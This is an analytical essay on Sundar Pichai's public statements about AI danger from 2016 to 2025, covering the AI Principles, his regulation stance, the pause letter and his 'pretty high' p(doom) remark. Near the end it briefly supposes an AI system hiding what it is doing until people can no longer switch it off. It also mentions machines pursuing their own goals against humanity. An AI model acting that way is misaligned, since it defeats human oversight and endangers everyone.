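# Sundar Pichai's public statements on AI danger, 2016 to 2025

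## What did Pichai say about AI danger before ChatGPT?

Sundar Pichai, an Indian-born engineer and business executive, has led Google since 2015 and its parent company, Alphabet, since December 2019. He had joined Google in 2004 and run its Chrome browser and then its Android phone software. By 2015 Google was a major centre of AI research. It had bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, and in 2015 it made TensorFlow, its in-house software for building machine-learning systems, available for free. Pichai has spoken publicly about the dangers of AI since at least 2017. His best-known remark on the subject came in June 2025, when he called the underlying risk "pretty high" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*).

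Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, and it is the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. "P(doom)" is the field's informal name for the probability that advanced AI destroys humanity or civilisation.

### The AI-first letter and the first worries

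In April 2016 Google's co-founder Larry Page let Pichai write most of the company's annual letter to stockholders. In *This year's Founders' Letter*, Pichai (2016) predicted that phones and other devices would matter less and less, and that the computer would become an assistant that follows a person through the day. "We will move from mobile first to an AI first world," he wrote, and "AI-first" became the name of Google's strategy. His examples of AI were voice search, translation, spam filters and a photo library that can find pictures of people hugging. He also celebrated AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol a month earlier. "The ultimate winner is humanity," he wrote, and he looked ahead to AI that would help with climate change and cancer diagnosis.

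Pichai's letter presented the AI-first strategy to the public without naming any danger from AI. He came closest when he promised that Google's services would help users while respecting their privacy and protecting their data, but a search company might make that promise even without AI. The omission is weak evidence of what he privately believed, because chief executives seldom use letters to stockholders to warn about their own products.

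By October 2017 interviewers were asking Pichai about AI danger. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had told US state leaders that summer that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". Musk also disliked Google Clips, a small camera that used AI to take photos automatically. Asked about Musk's views, Pichai told Bloomberg that "it's right to be concerned about A.I." and that "none of us have answers yet", as Mike Brown reported in *Elon Musk 'Right to be Concerned' About A.I., Google CEO Says*. He added that society cannot pause technology, so Google's part was to be a thoughtful and ethical steward of it.

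He went further that month in an interview with the Indian broadcaster NDTV, where he himself asked, "do we end up developing something we cannot control?" He called the concerns deep and real, and again said he did not think anyone had the answers. He then described the standard scenario, in which systems more intelligent than people pursue their own goals and make decisions that do not benefit humanity, and set it aside as one of "the far out concerns". He also used the word "far-fetched", which press accounts sometimes report as his view of such scenarios, but NDTV's text suggests he was answering a question about AI and civil war, so the word is poor evidence of his view on superintelligent machines.

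Most of the reasons he gave for calm in that interview concerned institutions. He had "a lot of faith in our global systems", he wanted the industry to regulate itself, and he pointed to genetics, where scientists had spent decades working out limits for their own field. He also observed that AI would enter areas the law already covers. A medical AI, for example, has to satisfy the rules of medicine. He repeated all of these points in later years.

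### More profound than fire

In his most quoted sentence about AI, Pichai called it one of the most important things humanity is working on, "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire". He was speaking in January 2018 at a San Francisco town hall sponsored by the technology site Recode and the broadcaster NBC. The hosts, Kara Swisher and Ari Melber, had opened the segment with a clip of HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They asked whether people should fear AI getting out of control and endangering jobs "or even humanity", according to a Fast Company report that Media Marketing reposted. Before making this comparison, Pichai mentioned the AI that people already use in Google's translation and photo tools.

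Swisher objected that fire is pretty good. Pichai replied, "Well, it kills people, too." In Android Authority's version of the exchange, he added that people had learned to harness fire for their benefit but had to overcome its downsides too.

Later retellings usually drop that second half, which makes the sentence read as a boast. Gizmodo read it that way and called it absurd, since the servers that house AI run on electricity. But Pichai was answering a question about danger. He was describing how much AI would change, for better and for worse, and did not say how likely the worse outcomes were. The analogy also rests on an unstated assumption that people can learn from AI's harms as they did from fire's. Fire has killed a great many people, but never so many at once that the survivors could not learn from it, and those who fear extinction from AI doubt that it will allow the same kind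 of learning.

A few days later, on 24 January, he made the comparison again at the World Economic Forum in Davos. CNN's *Google CEO* (2018) quotes him as saying "But the risks are important". He wanted "global multilateral frameworks" to deal with them, as governments had built for climate change, and said countries "have to agree to demilitarize AI". According to Bloomberg's account of the session, which NDTV carried, he called the risks "substantial" and asked for work on AI safety "from day one". He also doubted that military AI would give any nation a lasting advantage, because "everyone will have the same ability to get you back". This deterrence argument holds only if the technology spreads evenly and rivals can strike back after a first attack. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018) opens with the sentence that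 AI "will save us not destroy us", but this is the writer's summary, not a quotation from Pichai.

He has kept making the comparison since. Bloomberg's *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020) reported that he called AI "more profound than fire or electricity" at Davos in January 2020. He added the internet to the list in July 2021, in an interview reported in the BBC's *Google boss Sundar Pichai warns of threats to internet freedom*. He repeated the comparison on the American programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023, and Fortune (2023) pointed out that he had been making it for five years. In June 2025 the host of the Lex Fridman Podcast asked him to rank AI against earlier innovations such as electricity. Pichai recalled his old comparison and said "I still think that's the case". He wondered whether he was overrating AI because it was the newest invention, but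 concluded that it would be bigger than the others.

Pichai used the same sentence for seven years, so it is not evidence that he changed his mind. He had settled on the wording before most people had heard of language models, but a reader who sees only the 2023 or 2025 version may mistake it for new alarm or enthusiasm.

### The AI Principles of 2018

While Pichai was asking countries to demilitarise AI, Google was supplying the Pentagon with AI that analysed footage from military drones, under a contract called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, according to Kelleher (2018) in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google then confirmed that it would let the contract lapse, and days later, on 7 June, Pichai published a set of rules for the company's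 AI work (Associated Press, *Google rules out using AI for weapons or surveillance*, Daily Sabah, 2018).

In these AI Principles Google set itself seven aims. Its AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, undergo building and testing for safety, answer to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and go only to uses that fit the other six. The company then listed four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

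- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to injure them;
- surveillance tools that violate "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies built for ends that break well-established rules of international law or human rights.

Google called these "concrete standards", while Kelleher's headline called them vague, and the text partly supports both descriptions. The weapons ban is fairly definite, but the ban on overall harm let Google proceed despite a material risk of harm wherever it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". It is also unclear whether the weapons clause would have barred Project Maven, since software that tags cars and buildings in drone footage injures nobody directly. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with armed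 forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Google wrote two short passages on loss of control. It promised safety practices to avoid "unintended results that create risks of harm" and said its AI would stay under "appropriate human direction and control". It did not define "appropriate", and it created no outside body to check compliance. The whole document was self-regulation, so Google policed its own rules and could rewrite them, as it did in 2025.

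### From self-regulation to "needs to be regulated"

Pichai defended that approach in December 2018, in an interview with *The Washington Post* on the day he testified before Congress. He called fears about harmful uses of AI "very legitimate", according to the text NDTV republished, and said technology companies had to accept that they "just can't build it, and then fix it". He also said they had to make sure that AI with "agency of its own" did not harm humankind, but the newspaper quoted only those four words and paraphrased the rest, so it is hard to tell how much he meant by them.

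Pichai said it was hard to regulate a technology in its early days, but added, "I do think companies should self-regulate". He offered the AI Principles as an example, while admitting that Google might not have got everything right. He also cited again the geneticists who set limits on their own research. He thought self-restraint would matter most for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

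The *Post* contrasted these answers with two awkward cases. In the first, people outside Google had used TensorFlow, which Google had released publicly three years before, to automate the making of lifelike fake videos for harassment and disinformation. That looks much like building first and fixing later, although Google and Pichai replied that keeping the software locked up would have reduced public oversight and slowed progress on useful applications. The second was Project Dragonfly, Google's plan for a new product for the Chinese market. When asked whether such a product might let officials see who searches for forbidden subjects, Pichai declined to rule it out, saying, "It's a hypothetical." Google had promised six months earlier not to build surveillance tools that violate international norms, but Pichai would not say how that promise applied to this active project.

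Thirteen months later, in the *Financial Times* of 20 January 2020, Pichai wrote that there was "no question in my mind" that AI needs to be regulated, because "it is too important not to". He had taken charge of Alphabet seven weeks earlier. He argued that companies could not simply build new technology and "let market forces decide how it will be used", a遞passage quoted in 9to5Google's *Alphabet and Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for AI regulation*. He recalled that the combustion engine had brought accidents along with travel, and that the internet had made misinformation easier to spread. He considered the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, a strong foundation for AI rules. He thought existing medical regulation could cover devices such as AI-assisted heart monitors, but self-driving cars would need new rules from governments.

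The article departed from the 2018 interview on one point, as Pichai no longer presented self-regulation as enough. Much of the rest repeated his earlier positions. He had relied on medical regulation in 2017 and had asked for international agreements at Davos in January 2018. He also made his request conditional on regulation being "proportionate" and weighing potential harms against social opportunities. He closed the article by saying that AI could improve billions of lives and that "the biggest risk may be failing to do so". Two days later he said at Davos that "the biggest risk with AI may be failing to work on it" (Harris, 2020, *This is the biggest risk we face with AI*). He could hardly have ranked the risks that way if he had considered human extinction a serious possibility.

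### The critics of 2020

The *Financial Times* article appeared on the day Pichai spoke to a think tank in Brussels, where the European Union was drafting its own AI rules. He was due to meet Margrethe Vestager, the competition official whose office had fined Google billions of dollars. *Google CEO calls for regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, noted that he brought no specific proposals and suggested that Google might be hoping to head off a broader crackdown. Pichai also argued that companies like his needed a say in the rules, according to *Google chief urges 'proportionate' AI regulation* (2020) in The Jordan Times.

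Zakrzewski (2020) wrote in *Google's Sundar Pichai is the latest tech titan to embrace regulation* that Silicon Valley executives had begun to embrace regulation "as long as the rules are written on their terms". Her *Washington Post* column, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, grouped Pichai with the heads of Apple, Microsoft and Facebook, who had all asked for some kind of rules once they saw that rules were coming anyway. She added that there was also a commercial motive, because a company that already limits itself gains when the law makes its rivals do the same.

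The Next Web's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020) argued more harshly that Pichai had picked deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI) and facial recognition as his examples because Google made little money from either, and that he wanted governments to regulate his competitors' AI and leave his alone. This goes too far, because Pichai also asked for new rules on self-driving cars, and Alphabet's own company Waymo was already running a commercial ride service in Phoenix. Zakrzewski's milder charge holds up better, because Pichai left the content of the rules almost entirely open while insisting on a part in writing them. None of this proves that he was insincere, since he would have had the same commercial reasons to publish his article if he believed every word of it.

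### Which harms, and how far he spoke of extinction

The harms Pichai named in these years were mostly things people might do with AI. He spoke of weapons at Davos in 2018, and of deepfakes and "nefarious uses of facial recognition" in a 2020 *Financial Times* article. At Davos in 2020 he said facial recognition could lead to mass surveillance, for example. It is less clear whether he saw misinformation as a danger of AI. In the *Financial Times* he blamed its spread on the internet, and the list of surveillance, deadly weapons and misinformation that often accompanies his 2018 interview is the *Post*'s own summary of what he and other critics feared.

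Pichai said much less about machines escaping human control. He touched on it in his question to NDTV in 2017 and in his phrase about "agency of its own" a year later. In those years, Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were warning that AI could end humanity. Pichai called such concerns legitimate in general terms, but in these statements he did not mention extinction or give a probability for any catastrophe.

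Pichai's optimism rested on cooperation between countries. At Davos in 2020, he said AI was like the climate because no country could make itself safe alone. He expected governments to agree on AI as they had in the Paris climate accord, where "the world comes together, because everyone shares the climate", as Verdict quoted him. He was talking about a possible split between American and Chinese technology, but his reasoning that a shared danger brings people together is close to what he would say about p(doom) in 2025.

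In September 2022, twelve weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, an interviewer asked Pichai about Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google had fired that July. Lemoine had claimed that LaMDA, the company's language model for dialogue, could think and feel like a child aged seven to nine. Fortune (2022) reported that Pichai dismissed the idea of sentient or all-powerful AI. "I still think there's a long way to go," he said.

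## What did he say about the danger in 2023?

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT was released, Google began letting the public try its own chatbot, Bard. That same month, more than a thousand researchers and technology figures, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months.

### The *Hard Fork* interview

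Pichai discussed the letter with Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* and Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer, the hosts of the *Times* podcast *Hard Fork*, in an interview published on 31 March 2023. Earlier in the interview, according to the transcript, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), Newton brought up Blake Lemoine, the engineer who had thought LaMDA was sentient, and asked whether Pichai was worried that such beliefs would spread. Pichai said he was, and that he expected to "see more like this" as the models improved. This is compatible with his dismissal of sentient AI the previous September, because he was now talking about what users would believe.

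The signatories wanted to halt only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released that month. They asked laboratories to spend the pause writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. Mollman (2023) explained in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* that the signatories wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. They also asked whether society should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

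Pichai told his hosts that there was "merit to be concerned" and that he approved of the letter's spirit, though he might not agree with every detail. He remembered Musk being deeply worried about AI safety when they talked eight years earlier. When Roose asked whether Google would pause, Pichai said he could not see how anyone would do it. Roose suggested an email to his engineers, and Pichai asked what that would mean "if others aren't doing that". He saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved".

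Roose called this a collective action problem, in which everyone might gain if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone falls behind. That is a fair reason for Google not to stop by itself, but a much weaker reply to the pause letter, whose signatories had called on all laboratories to pause and named governments as the fallback. Pichai agreed with them that a pause might need governments, but he did not ask governments for one. Mollman wrote that he accepted the need for regulation, "if not a moratorium".

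Pichai preferred to talk about Asilomar, the 1975 conference in California where Paul Berg of Stanford and other biologists worked out voluntary rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 2017 and 2018 he had also pointed to their self-restraint. But this history supports the signatories' case more than his, because Berg and his colleagues had publicly asked scientists in 1974 to put off the riskiest of these experiments, and they held the conference during that pause. They were also a small field of mostly university researchers with no market to lose, so their success is weak evidence that rival companies would keep a similar promise.

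Newton then asked which law Pichai would like to see within six months, and suggested one that would keep the largest language models from running on any laptop. Pichai would not go into that much detail. He wanted privacy law fixed first, and he again favoured building on existing rules, such as those for health care. He saw some sense in requiring transparency so that people would know what others were developing, but he thought it would be hard to arrange worldwide. He repeated his 2020 line that AI was too important not to regulate, and added that it was also too important to regulate badly. Of his suggestions, only transparency is very relevant to the loss of control that the signatories feared, because privacy and medical rules deal with other harms.

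### His answer on extinction

Newton raised the long-term worry that AI might destroy civilisation, and asked whether Pichai thought AGI was coming and whether he wanted to build it. "It almost doesn't matter whether you've reached AGI or not," Pichai said, because very capable systems would bring enormous benefits and could do real harm, such as large-scale disinformation, whatever people called them. He did not say whether he wanted to build AGI.

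Roose asked more bluntly for the chance that more advanced AI could lead to "the destruction of humanity". Pichai gave no number, but said "there is a spectrum of possibilities" and included that outcome in it. He then said people disagreed about how capable language models were. Some saw them as statistical tools of limited power, while others saw "emergent capabilities", abilities that nobody designed but that appear as models grow. He said progress might "hit a wall" after two more rounds of models, though he doubted it, or the models might improve a great deal within two years, so people had to be vigilant.

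This answer commits him to very little, since someone could give it whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a million or one in three. It does rule out the view that extinction is impossible, and he added that he would never dismiss any of the concerns. He also turned to the dispute over capabilities, which may explain why he gave no number, since someone who cannot tell whether progress will stall or speed up has little basis for an estimate.

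He was more definite about his reasons for hope. He said that AI, like climate change, "affects everyone", and that "you can't unilaterally get safety in AI". He concluded that people would come together in time, saying "people will care and people will respond". He had used the climate comparison at Davos in 2020 to argue that countries would cooperate on AI, and he now used it to answer a question about extinction. Yet he based this optimism on the need for everyone to act together, which he had treated a few minutes earlier as the obstacle to a pause.

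Roose pointed out that Pichai was telling people to be concerned about AI while also saying that their concern made him less concerned, and asked which it was. Pichai answered that "the way you get things wrong is by not worrying about it", because people who ignore a danger are then taken by surprise. "Am I concerned? Yes," he said, but he was also "incredibly" optimistic and excited. He had hope that society would deal with the problem because so many people, some of them important, were worried about it. Newton asked whether he and Roose should keep writing nervous columns, and Pichai asked for some about the benefits too.

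Pichai's reply was not a contradiction, since a person can think a danger is serious and still be glad that others have noticed it. But he had shown only that people need to worry, and Roose could still ask how worry leads to protection. The pause letter was a recent example of worry that had not done so. More than a thousand worried people, many of them experts, had signed it, but Mollman ended his report by noting that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were "racing ahead".

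### *60 Minutes*

CBS broadcast an interview with Pichai on *60 Minutes* on 16 April. In the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), the correspondent Scott Pelley asked whether society is prepared for what is coming. Pichai first said no, because there "seems to be a mismatch" between how fast institutions adapt and how fast the technology develops. But he said he felt optimistic because he had seen "more people worried about it earlier in its life cycle" than with any other technology.

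He had said much the same on *Hard Fork*, but here he named the difficulty himself when he said that institutions were slower than the technology. Early worry helps only if they act on it before the technology outruns them. It is also doubtful that the worry about AI was unusually early. Berg and his colleagues called for their pause within about two years of the first recombinant DNA experiments, whereas researchers had been working on AI since the 1950s.

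Pelley also asked about skills that AI systems pick up unexpectedly. Pichai said that people in the field call part of this a "black box", because "you can't quite tell why it said this, or why it got wrong". He added that researchers had some ideas and that their understanding was improving. Pelley objected that Google had released the technology to society without fully understanding it. Pichai replied, "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either."

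That comparison is an incomplete defence. People trust one another without inspecting one another's brains, but they have thousands of years of experience of how other people behave, and courts and prisons for those who behave badly. In 2023 nobody had comparable experience of large language models. A company can also run the same model for millions of users at once, so a single hidden fault may show up everywhere. Pichai's admission matters more than his comparison, because developers who cannot tell why a model gave an answer will also find it hard to check what it would do in untested situations.

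That problem is part of what researchers call alignment, the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human values and intentions. Pichai used the word near the end of the broadcast. He said that developing aligned systems would take social scientists, ethicists and philosophers as well as engineers, and that society had to settle these questions: "It's not for a company to decide." He was mostly describing the choice of values, which should indeed involve people outside Google. Those who fear extinction tend to worry more about the technical problem of making a powerful system reliably follow any chosen values at all. Philosophers can help to state that problem, but a company that trains such systems cannot leave it to society to solve.

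### What kept him up at night

The most repeated line from the *60 Minutes* interview is missing from the transcript of the broadcast. CBS News published it in a separate clip, *Google CEO shares his concerns about AI*, in which Pelley asks Pichai what keeps him up at night about AI. Bloomberg's *Google CEO Warns Against Rush to Deploy AI Without Oversight* gives the start of his answer as "the urgency to work and deploy it in a beneficial way". He then added that AI "can be very harmful if deployed wrongly". He said the technology was moving fast and nobody had all the answers yet, and continued, "So does that keep me up at night? Absolutely."

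*The Guardian*, in a report that Jago News 24 reposted, left out the part about urgency and began the quotation at "It can be very harmful". This makes it seem that only the danger kept Pichai awake, when in the longer version he was also losing sleep over getting the technology out. The danger he described was that people would deploy AI badly, which covers both misuse and carelessness. He did not mention machines pursuing their own goals, which he had mentioned in 2017.

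Pichai was clearer than before about wanting laws. Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*, reports that he expected a "cat and mouse game" over deepfakes, like Google's long contest with spammers. He said better detection might not be enough, so there would have to be "consequences" for people who make deepfake videos that harm society. Bloomberg also quoted him as saying AI was "so different and so deep" that society would need regulations to help it adapt.

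His position on treaties is less clear. In the broadcast, Pelley summarized Pichai's view as being that society must adapt with regulations, laws to punish abuse and treaties among nations. In another clip, included in CBS News' *The Revolution; Nicolas Cage* (2023), Pichai himself put it more mildly, saying, "I think over time we would need to figure out global frameworks." Neowin's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for global AI regulations* reported that he saw AI as a threat to national security and predicted that countries would develop treaties on it over time. *The Guardian* wrote that he had called for a framework similar to the nuclear arms treaties. According to the same report, though, he was answering a question about whether such frameworks could be needed when he said, "We would need that," so he was endorsing an idea put to him rather than campaigning for it.

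### The *Financial Times* article

On 23 May Pichai published an article in the *Financial Times*, *Building AI responsibly is the only race that really matters* (2023). Its title refers to his complaint that some people had reduced the moment to a competitive race. He had similarly said on *Hard Fork* that the word "race" concerned him because AI could "cause harm in a deep way". Business Insider reported that he had accused some companies of overlooking safety in their hurry to be first, but he made no such accusation in his article.

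Most of the article is about AI's benefits and Google's precautions. For example, Google let only authorised partners use its experimental video dubbing service, which translates a speaker's words and matches the lip movements to the new language. It restricted access because the same tool could produce convincing fakes. Pichai also promised ways of identifying content that Google's services had made with AI. He reminded readers of his 2020 article and repeated that existing laws would be a useful starting point for regulation.

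He wrote of "potential harms" and "bad actors" but did not mention extinction or loss of control, eight weeks after he had discussed the destruction of humanity with Roose. An article timed for a visit to Europe, where lawmakers were working on AI rules, may have been the wrong place to raise those dangers. His treatment of international cooperation is more telling, because he named only the United States and Europe, which he called "strategic allies", and asked them to write "pro-innovation frameworks" together. He had told Roose that safety in AI depends on everyone, and if so, the United States and Europe cannot secure it by themselves.

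### The extinction statement

A week later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.

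Several of Pichai's senior colleagues signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, including Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, its co-founder Shane Legg and its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. James Manyika, who had appeared with Pichai on *60 Minutes* six weeks earlier, signed too, as did Marian Croak, who led Google's centre for responsible AI. A longer list from the Center for AI Safety adds the Google vice-presidents Yossi Matias and Jay Yagnik and dozens of the company's researchers.

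Pichai's name appears on neither list. His absence doesn't show what he believed, since he may have disagreed with the sentence, thought it unwise for the head of a publicly traded company to sign, or never considered it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, is also missing, although its chief technology officer and chief scientific officer both appear.

### What was new since 2018

When Roose asked about the destruction of humanity in 2023, Pichai answered directly and accepted that it could happen. In 2018, he had answered a question about danger to humanity with his fire comparison. "I'm an optimist," he said at Davos that January, and he was still one in 2023.

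Pichai had supported international agreements since 2018 and regulation since 2020. In 2023 he went further by asking for legal consequences for harmful deepfakes and accepting the comparison with nuclear arms control, but he did not say what an AI treaty should forbid.

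## What did he mean in 2025 by a risk that is "pretty high"?

Four months before he called the risk of AI "pretty high", Pichai told a summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out". He was talking about different dangers, so the two remarks don't conflict.

### The Paris speech

He spoke on 10 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of government meetings that began in Britain in 2023 with a focus on catastrophic risks. Axios reported in *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) that the Paris meeting instead "largely celebrated" AI's potential benefits, and named Pichai among the technology leaders who argued for acceleration in their speeches.

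In *The AI Action Summit* (2025), Google's text of the speech, Pichai talked mostly about what AI was already doing. More than 2.5 million researchers were using AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and Google's flood forecasts covered areas where 700 million people live. He said Google expected to invest about $75 billion that year. Near the end he listed some problems: factual errors, misuse such as deepfakes, effects on jobs, energy use, and unequal access to AI. He did not mention extinction or loss of control.

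He asked governments to deal with risks "without stymying innovation", fill gaps in existing laws rather than write new ones, and align their rules. In 2023 he had wanted countries to cooperate because no one could make AI safe alone, but in Paris he gave a business reason, that AI "can't flourish" under a patchwork of national rules.

Pichai supported his line about missing out with an argument from history. He said every generation worries that new technology will make its children's lives worse, and "it's almost always the opposite". He had learned maths with logarithmic tables and felt uneasy watching his children learn it with smartphones, but they had "turned out just fine". This is a sensible reply to people who fear that chatbots will spoil education, but it doesn't address the fear of extinction, since nobody thought smartphones might kill everyone. He had ranked the risks in almost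 the same words at Davos in 2020, and both times he named dangers that societies survive.

### The exchange with Fridman

On 5 June 2025 Lex Fridman, an American computer scientist who hosts a long-form interview podcast, published a conversation in which Pichai had to discuss the other kind of risk. According to the transcript, Pichai had already said that AI is capable of "recursively self-improving", meaning it can help build better versions of itself. He expected AGI slightly after 2030, but added that the AGI label mattered little, because by 2030 people would be dealing with both the good and the bad consequences of AI "in a big way".

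Fridman then brought up the long-term threat from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and p(doom), which he called a "ridiculous concept". He put his own p(doom) at about 10% and asked for Pichai's.

Pichai gave no figure. He said the question came up once in a while in Google's micro kitchens, which are staff snack areas. Drawing on his experience as a manager, he argued that a large organisation can achieve almost anything if its people share a goal, but that it is "very tough to organize all of humanity that way". A high p(doom) might do it, he said, because "at some point" everyone would unite to prevent the disaster and make more progress against it. He called this the risk's "self-modulating aspect". He thought the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", but this reasoning made him "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios", and he had "a lot of faith in humanity"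 to respond.

Fridman called this really well put but did not ask how high "pretty high" was. He moved on to the chance that humanity destroys itself without AI, and suggested that AI might save people from other threats. Pichai agreed.

### An unfinished sentence

Pichai may not have said the "pretty high" sentence exactly as people quote it. The podcast's transcript includes it twice because the episode opens with a highlight from the same answer. In the full conversation, the transcript reads "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". In the highlight, at 1 minute 38 seconds, it reads "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". According to the podcast's website, a person made the transcript and it may contain errors.

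Two other transcripts have the longer version in the conversation itself. Speak AI's *#471* is an unedited machine transcript that mistakenly gives "high" as "ai". CEOInterviews.AI's *#471* (2026) is less reliable, since it misdates the episode to July 2026 and omits Pichai's closing words about faith in humanity. Counting the highlight, three of the four renderings have the longer version, so he probably did say "but that doesn't mean".

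In the longer version, Pichai probably set out to say that his optimism doesn't mean the risk is low, dropped the sentence halfway, and started again with "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He went on "but I have a lot of faith in humanity", and that "but" makes sense only after an admission of danger. Taken literally, the longer version denies that the risk is high, but this reading is less likely because nobody would conclude from a man's optimism that he thinks the risk is high, so he would have had no reason to deny it.

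### How the remark spread

Eleven days later, Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quoted the sentence with an ellipsis in place of the disputed words, between "but" and "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". If Pichai broke off and started again, this was fair editing, but readers could not tell that the wording was disputed. Axios also reported his argument that humanity would rally, and correctly attributed the 10% figure to Fridman.

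Other writers were less careful. In *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom*, written for the technology site Windows Central, Okemwa took the quotation from Axios. In his headline, he applied "pretty high" to the probability of doom itself and wrote that Pichai hoped humanity would rally against "the imminent catastrophe", though Pichai had not called any catastrophe imminent. In September Axios used the shortened quotation again in *Amodei on AI* (2025), this time next to Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20%, where a reader could easily mistake it for another estimate of the same thing.

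Xony's online profile, *Sundar Pichai on Future of Artificial Intelligence*, says that Pichai puts p(doom) at around 10%, but that number is Fridman's. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista correctly reported that Pichai had not specified a figure. The campaign group ControlAI, which might have gained from a scarier account of his views, begins its quotation in *AI Industry Leaders* with his reasoning about why humanity would respond.

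### Underlying and remaining risk

Okemwa's headline goes wrong because it skips the word "underlying". Pichai did not define it, but the rest of his answer suggests that he meant the danger before counting what people do to prevent it. The remaining risk is what is left after they have responded:

remaining risk = underlying risk × (1 − the share of it that the response prevents)

If, for example, the underlying risk were 40% and the response prevented three quarters of it, the remaining risk would be 10%. Someone who believed those numbers could call the underlying risk "pretty high" and still give the same p(doom) as Fridman. If the response prevented 95% of it, the remaining risk would be 2%. Pichai gave no number for the underlying risk or for how much of it the response would prevent, so we can't work out a p(doom) from his answer. "Pretty high" is also vague, since most people would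 call a 1% chance of dying on a flight very high.

Pichai himself blurred the underlying risk with the risk that remains after people act to reduce it. People usually use p(doom) to mean a final estimate that already counts everyone's likely efforts, and in that sense his claim that a high p(doom) would bring about its own reduction is confused. The claim makes sense if he meant the underlying risk, or the risk as people see it at the time.

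The arithmetic also leaves out the chance that humanity never organises a response. Suppose, in the same invented example, that this chance is even. The remaining risk is 10% if humanity organises and 40% if it doesn't, which averages to 25%. An optimist and a pessimist could agree about the technology and still give very different estimates of the risk, because they disagree about whether people will organise.

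### Would people respond in time?

Pichai's argument works only if warnings come early enough for people to agree on what they mean, and if those people have the power to act together before anyone takes a step that cannot be undone. He gave no historical examples in his answer to Fridman, but the marketing news site PPC Land (2025) offered some, including the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the arms control agreements that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis.

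These are good examples. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol only two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other far less than most countries do now, but they still agreed to limit nuclear weapons because neither wanted to be destroyed. Extinction from AI would also kill everyone, so every government has a selfish reason to prevent it. Only a few companies are at the frontier, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government test early versions of their models before release, as GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports. Pichai's argument also doesn't require a world government, because even partial cooperation reduces the risk.

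But people could measure the ozone hole, and they had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima. With AI, the first convincing evidence might be the disaster itself. *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all the AI leaders Axios asked in private were most worried about a killer pathogen "spreading too silently, widely and quickly to stop". Axios called this plausible rather than likely, but if it happened, all of humanity would align against the danger too late. The same applies to an AI system that hides what it is doing until people can no longer switch it off.

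Official testing could give earlier warning, but only if people hear about the results. A confidential review may alert officials, but it can do little to align all of humanity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the White House in September to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models.

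Many experts have warned about AI, but people do not agree on what the warnings mean. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI scientist, considers it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some of the people giving estimates mean extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Most of the public finds AI only modestly useful, according to another Axios column, *Behind the Curtain* (2026), so many people have little in their own experience to make the danger seem real.

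Even people who agree may be unable to stop. Pichai said in 2023 that he could not see how Google would pause if others did not. When US Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the government could step in against an out-of-control AI, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on while America paused, as Axios reported in its June 2025 column. By September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, was saying publicly that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years. Yet this alarm had not produced the response Pichai expects. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) described the companies as going "full speed ahead, even as they practically beg for regulation or a global pause".

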